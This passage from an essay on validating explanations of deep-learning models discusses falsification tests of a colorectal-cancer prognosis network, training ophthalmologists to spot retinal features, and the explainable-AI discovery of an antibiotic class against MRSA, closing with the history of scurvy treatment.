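In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) tried to falsify another team's explanation of a network that predicts the course of colorectal cancer from images of tissue. According to that explanation, the network gives high scores to disorganised, fast-growing tumour, to tumour that has spread into nearby fat, and to an aggressive-looking boundary between the tumour and the surrounding tissue. They reasoned that if the explanation is good, someone who knows it should be able to predict the network's scores for new images, so a wrong prediction counts against it. After their tests, they tentatively added healthy glands to the list.

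The two methods test different links in Oh and Jin's chain. Predicting a network's scores tests whether an explanation is faithful to the network, and an explanation that mentioned a hospital's text tag could do very well on this test. The stain tests whether the map corresponds to something in the tissue. Researchers need both tests for a new phenomenon, since they could otherwise confirm a real feature that the network doesn't use.

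### Teaching people to use the feature

If a description is clear, people who had no part in the research should be able to learn it and apply it to new cases. Delavari and colleagues trained 26 ophthalmologists to look for the differences the team had found. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's, and no better than a group of people without medical expertise. They improved significantly after training.

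This goes further than the statistical tests, because a feature can differ between two groups on average and still be impossible to see in a single photograph. It also answers part of Boge's worry about features people have no concept for, at least in this case, because people could describe the features in ordinary terms such as "longer" and "darker".

Teaching people the proposed feature gives weaker evidence about the phenomenon than its place in the table suggests, because people could learn to recognise a text tag or an underexposed X-ray just as easily. They could also improve for reasons unrelated to the feature, as the grandmasters may have done when they learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. A control group could train on the same number of photographs, with descriptions of features that had failed the earlier tests. Comparing the two groups would help show whether people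 improved because they had the right descriptions.

### Changing the feature in an experiment

All the tests so far rely on observed associations between the feature and the outcome. In an experiment, researchers set the feature themselves. If they assign it at random, it can't depend on the clinic, the scanner or the patient's earlier treatment, even if nobody has thought of these factors. An experiment can therefore distinguish positioning from disease, or gravity from a spring, when no amount of observation would.

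Chemists can do this more easily than radiologists because they can obtain a molecule with a particular structure and test it. Wong and colleagues (2023) used this advantage in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for their effect on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and for toxicity to human cells. They used the results to train networks to predict both properties from a compound's structure, then applied the networks to about 12 million other compounds.

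For each promising compound, the team searched for the part of the molecule that accounted for its high score. An attribution map would also highlight parts of a molecule, but the team used each part to predict that other compounds containing it would also kill bacteria. They tested 283 compounds, and those that worked were disproportionately likely to contain one of these parts.

One group of compounds was active against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice. Follow-up laboratory experiments suggested that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity and electric charge that bacteria maintain across their membranes. The networks did not provide this explanation. The mouse results don't establish that the compounds are safe or effective in people.

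The laboratory results show that the networks found more than a quirk of the original dataset. They are less conclusive about the highlighted part, because two compounds usually differ in more than one place. The strictest test would compare molecules that are identical except for that part. Image features are harder to test this way. Editing a texture into a mammogram shows how the network responds, but it doesn't change the woman's risk of cancer. To test the effect on risk, researchers would have to change the tissue, perhaps in cells or animals, which they can't do until they know what produces the texture.

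Even a successful experiment can leave people with the wrong idea of what they changed. Boge and Mosig give the example of scurvy, which the naval surgeon James Lind treated with lemons in what many consider the first controlled trial in medicine. The British navy gave its sailors a daily ration of lemon juice from 1797, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Suppliers had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made it less effective. No one could explain the failures or produce a reliable substitute until researchers identified vitamin C in the 1930s.
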